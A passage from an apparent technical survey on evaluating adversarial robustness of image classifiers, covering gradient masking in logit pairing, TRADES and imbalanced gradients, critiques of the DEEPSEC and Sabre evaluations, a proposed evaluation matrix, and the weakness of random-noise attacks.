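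$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(z(x),\ z(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

where $z(x)$ is the list of logits, $D$ is a distance between two such lists, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. A network can make that term small by giving similar logits throughout the budget, or by giving similar logits only at the points where PGD tends to stop.

On ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, adversarial logit pairing had a reported accuracy of 27.9% under attacks that aimed for a random wrong label, compared with 1.5% for PGD training. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released model. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy a lot, and with up to 1,000 steps it fell to 0.6%. The method's creators replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models, so the two results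 aren't strictly comparable.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss lower and bumpier near the image, and PGD needed more steps to get through this region. They point out that logit pairing departs from the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. Its main loss is on clean images, and its training attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label instead of raising the loss for the true one.

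In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested more versions of the method on three datasets. These are some of their results on Tiny ImageNet, again with random target labels and a budget of 16/255. Logit squeezing is a related method that penalises large logits. It takes less compute because it needs no attack during training.

| Training | 10 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
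|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Logit pairing, released model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| PGD training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| PGD training with logit pairing | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released logit-pairing model ranks above PGD training in the first column and below it in the last. Under stronger attacks, PGD training kept 64% of its original accuracy, while the released model kept 11%. Adding logit pairing to PGD training made almost no difference to robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

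Restarts mattered even more on MNIST. Logit squeezing scored 70.6% under the usual 40-step PGD, 39.0% under 200 larger steps, and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts. For a related method that pairs clean images, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss from every restart on individual images. On some images, only a few starting points led to a high loss. Such a wide spread is a useful warning of gradient masking, since Mądry and colleagues had not seen one in their own restarts.

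Not all the evidence counts against logit pairing. On MNIST, a network that used adversarial examples only in the pairing term kept 88.9% accuracy after 10,000 restarts, slightly more than the 88.0% for PGD training. The same approach was also slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10. Mosbach and colleagues say it is unclear whether the extra accuracy is real robustness or further distortion of the loss.

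### Unstable runs of TRADES

TRADES, which is still a common baseline, also compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. It minimises

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\ p(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on keeping predictions stable near each image.

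Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 several times with the same settings and different random seeds. Some runs were normal and some were not, as these two show:

| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square Attack (gradient-free) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
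| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable run scores higher than the regular one on clean images and under PGD, but it is about half as robust. Researchers often save the version of a network that does best under PGD during training, which makes them more likely to keep a masked one.

Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under the Square Attack. With a batch size of 256, all ten runs were unstable at $\beta = 1$, seven of ten at $\beta = 3$, and none at $\beta = 6$. Smaller batches and larger learning rates made instability more common. It was less common on CIFAR-10, where one of six runs was unstable at $\beta = 1$ and none were at the higher values.

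These rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in most experiments. When they lowered it during training, as people usually do, none of three runs at $\beta = 3$ was unstable. If 70% of runs were still unstable, the chance of three stable runs would be only about 3%. But at $\beta = 1$ all three runs still failed, with average accuracy of 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

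Li and colleagues used two measurements to detect the problem during training. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) estimates how much further the loss could rise if it were linear around the point $x^{(k)}$ where PGD stopped. With $g$ as the gradient at that point,

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 - \big\langle x^{(k)} - x,\ g \big\rangle$$

If PGD stops at the change $(0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$ with the earlier gradient $g = (0.5, -0.2, 0.1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the third pixel is at the wrong end of its range. FOSC is $0.08 - 0.06 = 0.02$, which is the rise still available from moving that pixel to the other end. A high value means that PGD hasn't converged, but a low value isn't always reassuring, because FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, as in the saturated ballot classifiers.

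The other measurement is the average cosine similarity between the signs of the gradients at different PGD steps. It falls when the attack keeps changing direction. In an unstable run, both measurements changed sharply in the same epoch, while accuracy under PGD hardly changed.

In some epochs of that run, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, the same anomaly seen in FGSM training. When the instability began, the weight gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches, while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed fairly steady. This supports Li and colleagues' view that matching one output to another without using the true label contributes to the instability.

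Some runs recovered on their own after a sudden drop in clean training accuracy, which suggested a remedy. If FOSC exceeds a threshold at the end of an epoch, the trainer adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. The noise should cause a large weight update that moves the network out of the bumpy region. The trainer also does not save any version with a high FOSC. On previously unstable seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, almost the same as in regular runs, while accuracy under PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%.

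### Imbalanced gradients

PGD can also fail when the loss is fairly smooth and the gradient is far from zero. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) considers the margin loss $z_{\max} - z_y$, the logit loss from the ballot tests. An attack can raise this loss by raising the strongest rival's logit or lowering the true class's. If these require opposite changes to the input, the one with the steeper gradient determines the direction, even if that direction doesn't help the attack succeed.

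Suppose the input is a single number, the clean input is 0, and the budget is 2. The logits take these values, joined by straight lines:

| Input | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class's logit | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Rival's logit | 7.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Rival's lead | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

Near 0, moving right lowers the true class's logit three times as fast as it lowers the rival class's. PGD on the margin loss therefore moves right and ends at 2, where the classifier is still correct. An attack that maximised only the rival class's logit would move left and succeed at −2.

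Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition attack works this way. For the first 20 of its 100 steps it either raises the rival's logit or lowers the true one, alternating between restarts, and then it switches to the full margin loss. They ran it on 17 defences for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, including these:

| Training | PGD, cross-entropy | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
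| PGD training | 45.3% | 44.7% | 44.5% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 52.7% | 52.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.1% | 45.1% | 36.5% |
| Feature scattering | 69.4% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.2% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.6% | 39.9% | 34.2% |

The last four defences all score much higher than PGD training against PGD but lower against AutoAttack. AutoAttack exposed most of PGD's overestimate of their robustness, partly because it tries different wrong classes as targets. Replacing two of its four attacks with versions of margin decomposition lowered accuracy by at most another 0.4 points.

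Adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral training all use label smoothing, which Ma and colleagues suspected of masking gradients. Label smoothing pushes the logits of the wrong classes towards a common value, which would leave them with small gradients and let the true class's logit dominate. To test this, they added strong label smoothing to ordinary PGD training, a reliable multi-step method. Accuracy under PGD rose from 45.3% to 51.2%, but accuracy under margin decomposition barely changed, from 44.7% to 44.5%, so the gain of nearly 6 points was false robustness.

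The usual signs of masking don't reveal this problem. On the adversarial interpolation network, PGD was stronger than FGSM, transfer attacks were weak, and an unlimited perturbation budget reduced accuracy to zero. A gradient-free attack did slightly worse than PGD because it maximised the same misleading loss. Using 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered accuracy only from 72.5% to 70.7%. Comparing cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss isn't a reliable check either. The gap was 8 points in the original feature-scattering results, but Ma and colleagues found almost none on the model they tested.

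### Multi-step training that has held up

Ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 lost less than 1 point of accuracy when Ma and colleagues switched from PGD to AutoAttack. It differs from the failed methods in several ways. It uses the same loss on the true label for both the attack and training, whereas logit pairing and TRADES reward similar outputs on clean and attacked images. It also adds no label smoothing, and its good results come from attacks in the norm it was trained on.

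None of these differences guarantees robustness. The $\ell_2$ experiment on MNIST suggests that PGD training can fail to reach a masked solution even when one exists with a lower training loss. Departing from the ordinary objective doesn't always cause masking either, since the published TRADES model lost only 2.4 points under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues' regular and unstable runs differed only in the random seed. An evaluator therefore has to attack each particular network, and a matrix with one trained network per row can miss failures that occur only with some seeds.

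## Which mistakes in building the matrix imitate masking or hide it?

Mixing norms or choosing a bad step size can produce the same odd accuracies as masked gradients and so make a sound network look masked. Other mistakes make a masked network look robust, usually because the evaluator left out the attack or comparison that would have exposed the masking.

### Different norms

Comparing attacks that use different norms can imitate masking, because a classifier with useful gradients can withstand perturbations bounded in one norm and still be vulnerable to those bounded in another. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network trained against $\ell_\infty$ PGD keeps 50% accuracy under that attack but only 10% under the original Carlini-Wagner attack with an $\ell_2$ budget. The gap may come from the change of norm rather than from masked gradients that made PGD fail.

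Suppose one classifier labels an image with 3072 pixel values "bright" if a particular pixel value exceeds 0.5, and another does so if the average of all the values exceeds 0.5.

| Classifier | Clean image | $\ell_\infty$ attack, budget 8/255 | $\ell_2$ attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | value 0.70 | 0.67, label holds | 0.20, label flips |
| Average brightness | average 0.52 | 0.49, label flips | 0.51, label holds |

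The $\ell_2$ attacker can use the whole budget of 0.5 on one pixel when the classifier's score depends only on that pixel. When the score depends on the average, the attacker has to spread the budget over all 3,072 values, which lowers each by only $0.5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.009$. Both scores are linear, so their gradients are accurate everywhere and neither classifier masks them.

Robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes guarantees a little $\ell_2$ robustness, because a change with an $\ell_2$ length of 8/255 can't alter any pixel by more than 8/255. But that length is about 0.03, a sixteenth of the usual $\ell_2$ budget, so an $\ell_\infty$-trained network that fails against an $\ell_2$ attack may simply lack $\ell_2$ robustness.

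To test for masking, the evaluator should compare attacks in the same norm. Tramèr and Boneh did this with their $\ell_\infty$-trained MNIST network, and the gap in accuracy between $\ell_2$ PGD and the $\ell_2$ Boundary Attack shows masking. If both attacks had left about the same low accuracy, they would have had no reason to suspect masking.

The average $\ell_2$ length of an attack's changes doesn't determine whether they fit an $\ell_\infty$ budget, so the evaluator has to measure the largest change to any pixel value in each image. In Vivek and Babu's tests, the original Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average $\ell_2$ change of 0.88 to fool the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. A change of that length alters each pixel value by about 4/255 if it is spread evenly over the image, which is within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, but by about 22/255 if it is spread evenly over only 100 values,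 which exceeds the budget.

### Wrong budgets and steps

A bug can also let an attack exceed its budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes such a bug in an attack on a defence that combines predictions made at several image resolutions. Some changes reached 160/255, twenty times the intended $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. With the limit enforced, the defence kept some robustness. Someone comparing the faulty attack with a correct PGD column would have seen a large gap and might have attributed it to masking.

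Too few PGD steps can make a network look masked when it isn't. With a budget of 8/255, ten steps of 0.5/255 from the original image move a pixel by at most 5/255, while FGSM uses the full budget. FGSM will then do more damage than PGD on a network with a nearly linear loss, which normally suggests that PGD's gradients are useless. Here, 40 steps of the same size would restore the expected order.

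A short run can also hide masking, as Pan's three-step PGD did, and so can steps that are too large. With a budget of 8/255, a step of 16/255 moves any pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its allowed range, wherever it started. PGD then tests only the extreme values and can miss the high loss that FGSM-trained networks often have at smaller changes.

### DEEPSEC

In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) tried to build the whole matrix at once, implementing 16 attacks and 13 defences on one platform and comparing them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Three of the defences were detectors, which try to recognise attacked images. The team concluded that all the defences were "more or less effective" against existing attacks, and that $\ell_\infty$ attacks transfer between models much better than $\ell_2$ attacks or attacks that limit the number of changed pixels ($\ell_0$).

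Their procedure trained undefended models, attacked those, saved the resulting images, and then showed the same images to every defended model. With $f_0$ as the undefended model, each cell therefore holds

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f_i\big(a_j(f_0, x_t)\big) = y_t\right]$$

where a white-box cell would have $a_j(f_i, x_t)$. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, objects that Ling and colleagues present this as a white-box evaluation although every attack is a transfer attack. He grants that it measures how well attacks transfer, and says that its conclusions should go no further.

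This design hides masking because no attack uses a defended model's gradients. Readers therefore can't compare transfer attacks with direct ones, or check whether PGD beats FGSM when both are run directly on the defence. A defence can also resist transferred examples but remain weak against direct attacks, as the ensemble-trained ImageNet network of Tramèr and colleagues did.

Carlini also found errors in the code. He examined four attacks and one defence, and all five had at least one significant flaw. These are the success rates on undefended MNIST models, with a budget of 0.3 for every attack except the saliency-map one:

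| Attack | DEEPSEC | Carlini's comparison figure |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% |
| BIM (PGD without the random start) | 75.6% | 100% |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% |
| Saliency-map attack | 76% | 95% |

The figures for FGSM and the saliency-map attack come from runs of other code, and the 100% figures come from earlier research. In a draft of the critique, Carlini says he checked FGSM by copying the model into another software library, making adversarial examples there, and running them on DEEPSEC's original model. They fooled the original just as often, which rules out a difference between the two copies as the explanation.

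Ling and colleagues implemented PGD training incorrectly. They mixed clean images into the loss, used a smaller network than Mądry and colleagues recommend, and trained for 20 epochs instead of the original 83. Perhaps for these reasons, they found that a weaker form of adversarial training did better. A reader might have blamed PGD training itself for the poor result.

Another mistake is to calculate each attack's success rate on a different set of images. This can make a table appear to show masking, because a single-step attack may seem to beat an iterative one. Ling and colleagues compared LLC, which takes one step towards the least likely class, with ILLC, its iterative version. Against the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, LLC had a success rate of 39% and ILLC 16.3%, so the single step looked more than twice as strong. But each rate covered only the images with which that attack had fooled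 the undefended model, which were 134 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. The rates therefore correspond to about 52 successes for LLC and 163 for ILLC, and LLC's other 866 images were not tested on the defence.

DEEPSEC gave no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If two cells each vary that much, their difference has a standard deviation of $6.8\sqrt{2} \approx 9.6$ points, so a gap of less than about 19 points between single runs could easily be chance.

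Ling and colleagues also averaged each defence's results across norms. According to Carlini, averaging this way assumes an attacker who picks an $\ell_\infty$ attack half the time, an $\ell_2$ attack 45% of the time and an $\ell_0$ attack 5% of the time. No real attacker would do this. The CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 were also about three and six times the usual ones.

Ling and colleagues adjusted each detector's threshold separately for each attack, to keep the false-alarm rate on clean images roughly equal. Carlini points out that a defender has to choose a threshold before knowing which attack will come, and that the false-alarm rates still ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%.

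Ling and colleagues say on the platform's code page that they rebuilt all the code to make it more readable and adaptable, but they do not answer the critique there.

### The cost of averaging

A competition that Google Brain organised at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, shows how much an average can hide. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. Entrants submitted 107 defences, 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label and 65 that aimed for a chosen one. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret ImageNet-style images, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. The attackers could neither see nor query the defences.

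A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks that ran properly. Afterwards, the organisers calculated each defence's lowest accuracy under any single attack, but they didn't use it for the ranking.

| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
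| 56 | Ensemble-trained baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defence labelled 691,044 of 725,000 images correctly, across 145 attacks on 5,000 images each. Leaving out the attack that cut its accuracy to 11.8% would raise its average only from 95.3% to 95.9%, so an attack that defeats the defence almost completely barely changes the average. Attacks aiming for a chosen label made this worse because they are much weaker but counted equally.

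If the organisers had ranked defences by their lowest accuracy, Moraes would have won. His lowest accuracy, 53.6%, is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because every attack was a transfer attack. The defence that actually won used a neural network to remove the perturbation before classification, much like the ImageNet denoiser that Uesato and colleagues broke.

The baseline was Tramèr and colleagues' network, which had led the opening round. It classified 97.9% of the clean images correctly, so even its average of 77.3% didn't show that one transferred attack had fooled it almost every time.

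### The Sabre case

Sabre filters an image or sound recording before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Diallo and Patras presented it in 2024 at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, and reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defences. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found several signs that the evaluation was flawed.

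On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack, 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under 20-step PGD. In another test, 100 steps of PGD did less damage than one step of FGSM. The paper also reported about 92.66% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

The comparison with PGD training was faulty too. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, Diallo and Patras reported an accuracy of about 30% for PGD training, but earlier work had found around 90%. Even if Sabre's own figures had been right, its improvement over PGD training would have been much smaller than the comparison suggested.

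The cause was one line of code in the evaluation, which wrapped Sabre's filter in backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique for attacking defences that have no useful derivative. The wrapper made the attack compute gradients as if the filter returned its input unchanged. Sabre's filter was differentiable, so this replaced a good gradient with a poor one.

Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the original evaluation. Accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 fell below 5% with 7 PGD steps and to 0% with 100 steps. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 also fell to 0%.

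Diallo and Patras then released a version that rounded the pixel values, and told Carlini that they had always intended this step but hadn't thought it important enough to describe. Their rounding function was meant to have a useful derivative. For an input $x$ and a small positive constant $e$, the code returns

$$r(x) = \mathrm{round}(x) - e\,x, \qquad r'(x) = -e$$

except at the points where the rounded value jumps. The derivative should be positive, since raising a pixel tends to raise its rounded value. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny $e$ sends them the wrong way. This time Carlini *added* a BPDA wrapper, around the rounding. On CIFAR-10 the attack then succeeded every time, although on a model that he had trained himself using the published code.

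On MNIST, where the new version of Sabre turned every pixel black or white, the attack succeeded 21% of the time. Some of this robustness is real, because a change of at most 0.3 can't push a fully black or white pixel past the halfway point. But researchers had reported in 2017 that such rounding alone limited attacks to a 13% success rate, so the rest of Sabre seems to have weakened the defence.

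A third version rounded its inputs to eight levels and made no attempt to provide a useful derivative. The gradient was therefore zero, and PGD left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 90%. Carlini removed the rounding while making the adversarial examples and restored it to classify them, and accuracy fell to 0%. In a fourth version, which had no rounding, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. When Carlini reversed the direction of PGD's steps, accuracy dropped to 4%. He doesn't explain why the gradient pointed backwards.

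Diallo and Patras replied to the criticisms of their evaluation in a statement that Carlini prints in full. They say that Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, which would explain why accuracy rises under attack. This may be true, but 95.68% can't be the robust accuracy when clean accuracy is 83.57%. They also accept the theoretical argument about the budget of 0.5, but answer that no attack is guaranteed to find the perturbations it describes. That concedes the point, because the test is meant to reveal when an attack fails to find perturbations that exist.

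Diallo and Patras attribute the weak PGD-trained baseline to training with 7 attack steps instead of 40. They also say that their threat model covered only attacks using gradients, which ruled out gradient-free attacks and random noise. Carlini answers that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it. Diallo and Patras also differed from Carlini on what an adaptive attack is. They took it to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and left attacks designed against Sabre for future work.

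### Attacks that fail together

Diallo and Patras tested Sabre with FGSM, PGD, a version of PGD for randomised defences, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, and described these as five distinct types. Carlini considers them nearly identical. Most of the attacks used gradients from the same code, so one faulty wrapper could corrupt the results in all of those attacks' columns.

Suppose an attack misses an existing adversarial example 30% of the time. If five attacks miss independently, the probability that all five miss the same example is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. If they all miss for the same reason, such as a zero gradient, the probability stays at 30%, so the extra columns in the matrix add no evidence even though they look like confirmation.

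Adding an attack to the matrix is useful if there is some reason to expect it to succeed where the others fail, even if it is related to them. For example, changing only the loss was enough to expose the saturated ballot classifiers.

Even a varied set of attacks can be too weak. Croce and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 comparison by Dong and colleagues left out some of the best attacks and defences, and in a few cases reported higher robustness for a defence than its designers had. For the same model, images and budget, the published accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a higher figure means the new attack is weaker. Croce and colleagues also warn that some attacks may have overfitted to the public models of Mądry and colleagues, because researchers have tested so many attacks on those models.

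### MultiRobustBench

A table can usefully mix norms if it is meant to measure robustness to many kinds of change. Dai and colleagues designed MultiRobustBench for this. Besides $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes to CIFAR-10 images, its attacks include colour shifts, small pixel movements and elastic distortion. With each strength counted as a separate attack, the table has 180 attacks and 2,880 cells.

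Raw accuracies aren't comparable across such different attacks, so the benchmark divides each by the accuracy of a specialist, a smaller network trained against that particular attack:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of the model under the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the specialist under the attack}}$$

If the specialist keeps 60% accuracy and the model keeps 30%, the score is 50. Specialists only approximate the best possible accuracy, so a score can exceed 100.

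The best average score over the 180 attacks was 67.76, and the best worst-case score was 3.30. The three models with the highest worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average score.

The low worst-case scores aren't evidence of masking, because no model had trained on every type of attack. Most of the hardest attacks move pixels around, which $\ell_p$ training doesn't cover. On elastic distortion, the best model scored 38.48 on average.

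The average and the worst case can move in opposite directions. Dai and colleagues trained networks against a perceptual attack, which uses another network to limit how different the altered image looks. During training, the average score rose while the worst-case score fell, because the networks became weaker against elastic distortion. Anyone who used the average to decide when to stop training would have missed the drop.

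### A specification for a fair matrix

For CIFAR-10 classifiers with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the following columns would avoid most of these mistakes. All the attacks should be untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success.

| Column | Settings | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Unaltered images | No attack should leave higher accuracy |
| FGSM | One step of 8/255 | PGD should do at least as well |
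| PGD, cross-entropy | 20 and 100 steps of 2/255, five random starts | The longer run should add little |
| PGD, Carlini-Wagner loss | The same steps and starts | A large gap suggests that one loss is misleading |
| Transfer | FGSM and PGD examples from an undefended and a PGD-trained network | White-box PGD should do more damage |
| Gradient-free | The same budget, with the number of queries stated | White-box PGD should usually do more damage |
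| Adaptive | Designed for the defence in that row | Should be at least as strong as any other column |

Besides the new defence, the matrix needs three rows with predictable results. An undefended network should fall to nearly 0% accuracy under PGD, and a PGD-trained network should match its published accuracy. An FGSM-trained network already known to mask its gradients should show high accuracy under FGSM and almost none under PGD. If the matrix doesn't show that gap, it can't be relied on to reveal masking in the new defence.

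Each row should use the same architecture and training data where the defence allows it, and the evaluator should fix all its settings before running any attack. Training each network from five random seeds would help catch unstable methods. If one run in six fails, as with TRADES on CIFAR-10 at its lowest setting, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of five will fail.

Every cell should use the same set of at least 1,000 images, and images the network misclassifies before the attack should count as errors. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 images and about 1 point with 10,000. The evaluator should save the attacked images, check that no pixel has changed by more than 8/255 or left the valid range, and classify them again with the complete defence, including any step removed to help the attack.

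Each row should end with its lowest accuracy and its per-image worst case, not an average. Other norms belong in separate tables with their own budgets. In an $\ell_2$ table, the original Carlini-Wagner result would be the share of images that the network classifies correctly when clean and that need a change larger than 0.5 to fool it.

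## What can random noise reveal?

Random noise doesn't use the classifier's gradient, so gradient masking can't weaken it. It is therefore a useful baseline for the gradient attacks in a matrix. Evaluators can measure accuracy on images with random changes of the permitted size, try a huge number of random changes to each image to find one that fools the classifier, or take a small random step before computing a gradient.

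For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the evaluator can generate random-sign noise by adding $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to each pixel value with equal probability. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the evaluator picks a random direction and scales it to length $\varepsilon$. If the model is more accurate under a gradient attack than under noise with the same budget, the gradient is less useful than chance for finding inputs that the model misclassifies.

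If a classifier mislabels an image in 0.1% of draws of random noise, one draw will almost certainly miss the error, but 10,000 draws will almost certainly find it. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 draws per image, and Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more. The evaluator counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly in every draw.

This brute-force search takes a billion classifications to make 100,000 draws for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest searching around a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand samples. They start with large changes and, after each success, accept only smaller ones.

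### Why noise is a weak attack

Take a loss that is linear in the $d$ pixel values, with gradient $g$. FGSM raises it by $\varepsilon\lVert g \rVert_1$. Random-sign noise changes it by

$$\Delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i g_i$$

where each $s_i$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each term has mean zero and variance $\varepsilon^2 g_i^2$. The signs are independent, so the variances add:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{sd}(\Delta) = \varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2} = \varepsilon\lVert g \rVert_2$$

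FGSM's gain is therefore $\lVert g \rVert_1 / \lVert g \rVert_2$ standard deviations of the noise. If the entries of $g$ look like draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, then $\lVert g \rVert_1 \approx d\tau\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $\lVert g \rVert_2 \approx \tau\sqrt{d}$, so

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert_1}{\lVert g \rVert_2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}} \approx 44 \quad \text{for } d = 3072$$

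With an average absolute gradient of 0.01, an FGSM step of 8/255 raises a linear loss by about 0.96. Random-sign noise of the same size changes the loss with a standard deviation of 0.022, and lowers it half the time. The best of 100,000 draws will typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of roughly 0.10, which is a tenth of what FGSM achieves with one gradient.

The ratio depends on how the gradient is spread over the image. It rises to 55 if every entry has the same size and falls to 1 if only one pixel value affects the loss. In the second case, random-sign noise does as well as FGSM half the time.

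Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made a similar argument about training in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which introduced FGSM. Noise with mean zero has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so many noisy training images are no harder than clean ones. They tested this on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. An undefended network's error rate under FGSM was 89.4%. Training with random-sign noise gave 86.2%, and training with noise drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ gave 90.4%. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, although FGSM is a poor test of a network trained this way.

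*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that when the decision boundary curves only slightly, random noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest adversarial change. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same scaling for both kinds of noise on linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights. On a CIFAR-10 image, where $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, an adversarial change of length 0.1 would correspond to noise of length 5.5, eleven times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

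### When noise succeeds

Random noise is a weak attack, so its successes can reveal that a gradient attack is working badly. Suppose a few of 100,000 random draws within the budget fool a classifier on one image. If the loss were nearly linear, those draws would have raised it by about four standard deviations, and FGSM could raise it as much with about a tenth of the budget. A gradient attack that fails on that image with the whole budget must therefore be working badly. Masking is a likely cause, though a bug or poor settings could also explain the failure.

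Before counting a success, the evaluator should check that the classifier labels the clean image correctly and that the noisy image stays within the budget. Gaussian noise often exceeds an $\ell_\infty$ limit because its values are unbounded. If the classifier is randomised, the evaluator should also classify the noisy image several times, since some errors will occur by chance in 100,000 queries.

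Noise can also give a rough estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes an image that a classifier mislabelled about 1.7% of the time under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the boundary were flat, this error rate would put it 2.12 standard deviations away, at an $\ell_2$ distance of $2.12 \times 0.05 \approx 0.106$. PGD found an error at a distance of 0.12, close to this estimate. If PGD had found nothing closer than 1, its gradients would have been suspect. The estimate is less reliable for a strongly curved boundary.

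### When noise fails

Even if random noise produces no adversarial examples, the classifier may still be easy to fool and may still mask its gradients. For example, suppose a classifier averages all 3,072 values of an image, rounds the average to the nearest hundredth, and labels the image "bright" if the result exceeds 0.5. For an image with an average of 0.52, the gradient is zero, so FGSM and PGD fail. Random-sign noise of 8/255 also fails, because it changes the average by a standard deviation of only 0.0006, and flipping the label would take a drop of more than 26 standard deviations. Yet lowering every value by 8/255 brings the average down to 0.49 and flips the label.

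Many draws without a success do limit how much of the permitted region the classifier gets wrong. If it mislabels a share $p$ of the region, the probability that $n$ uniform draws all miss the errors is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no success in 100,000 draws, $p$ is therefore below about 0.003% with 95% confidence.

An attacker needs only one misclassified point, which random noise can easily miss. If the label in the earlier linear-loss example with 3,072 inputs flips once the loss has risen by half of FGSM's full gain, the misclassified share of the region is below $10^{-106}$. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers. No practical amount of sampling would find a misclassified point, while FGSM reaches one with half the perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues make the same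 point with a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

Real networks aren't linear, but Mądry and colleagues saw a similar gap between random points and points that PGD found. Along a straight line between two of PGD's loss peaks for the same image, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point. High accuracy under random noise is therefore very weak evidence of robustness.

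### A random step before the gradient

Noise is more useful when it only chooses where to compute the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues proposed an attack that takes a random step of size $\alpha$ and spends the rest of the budget on one gradient step:

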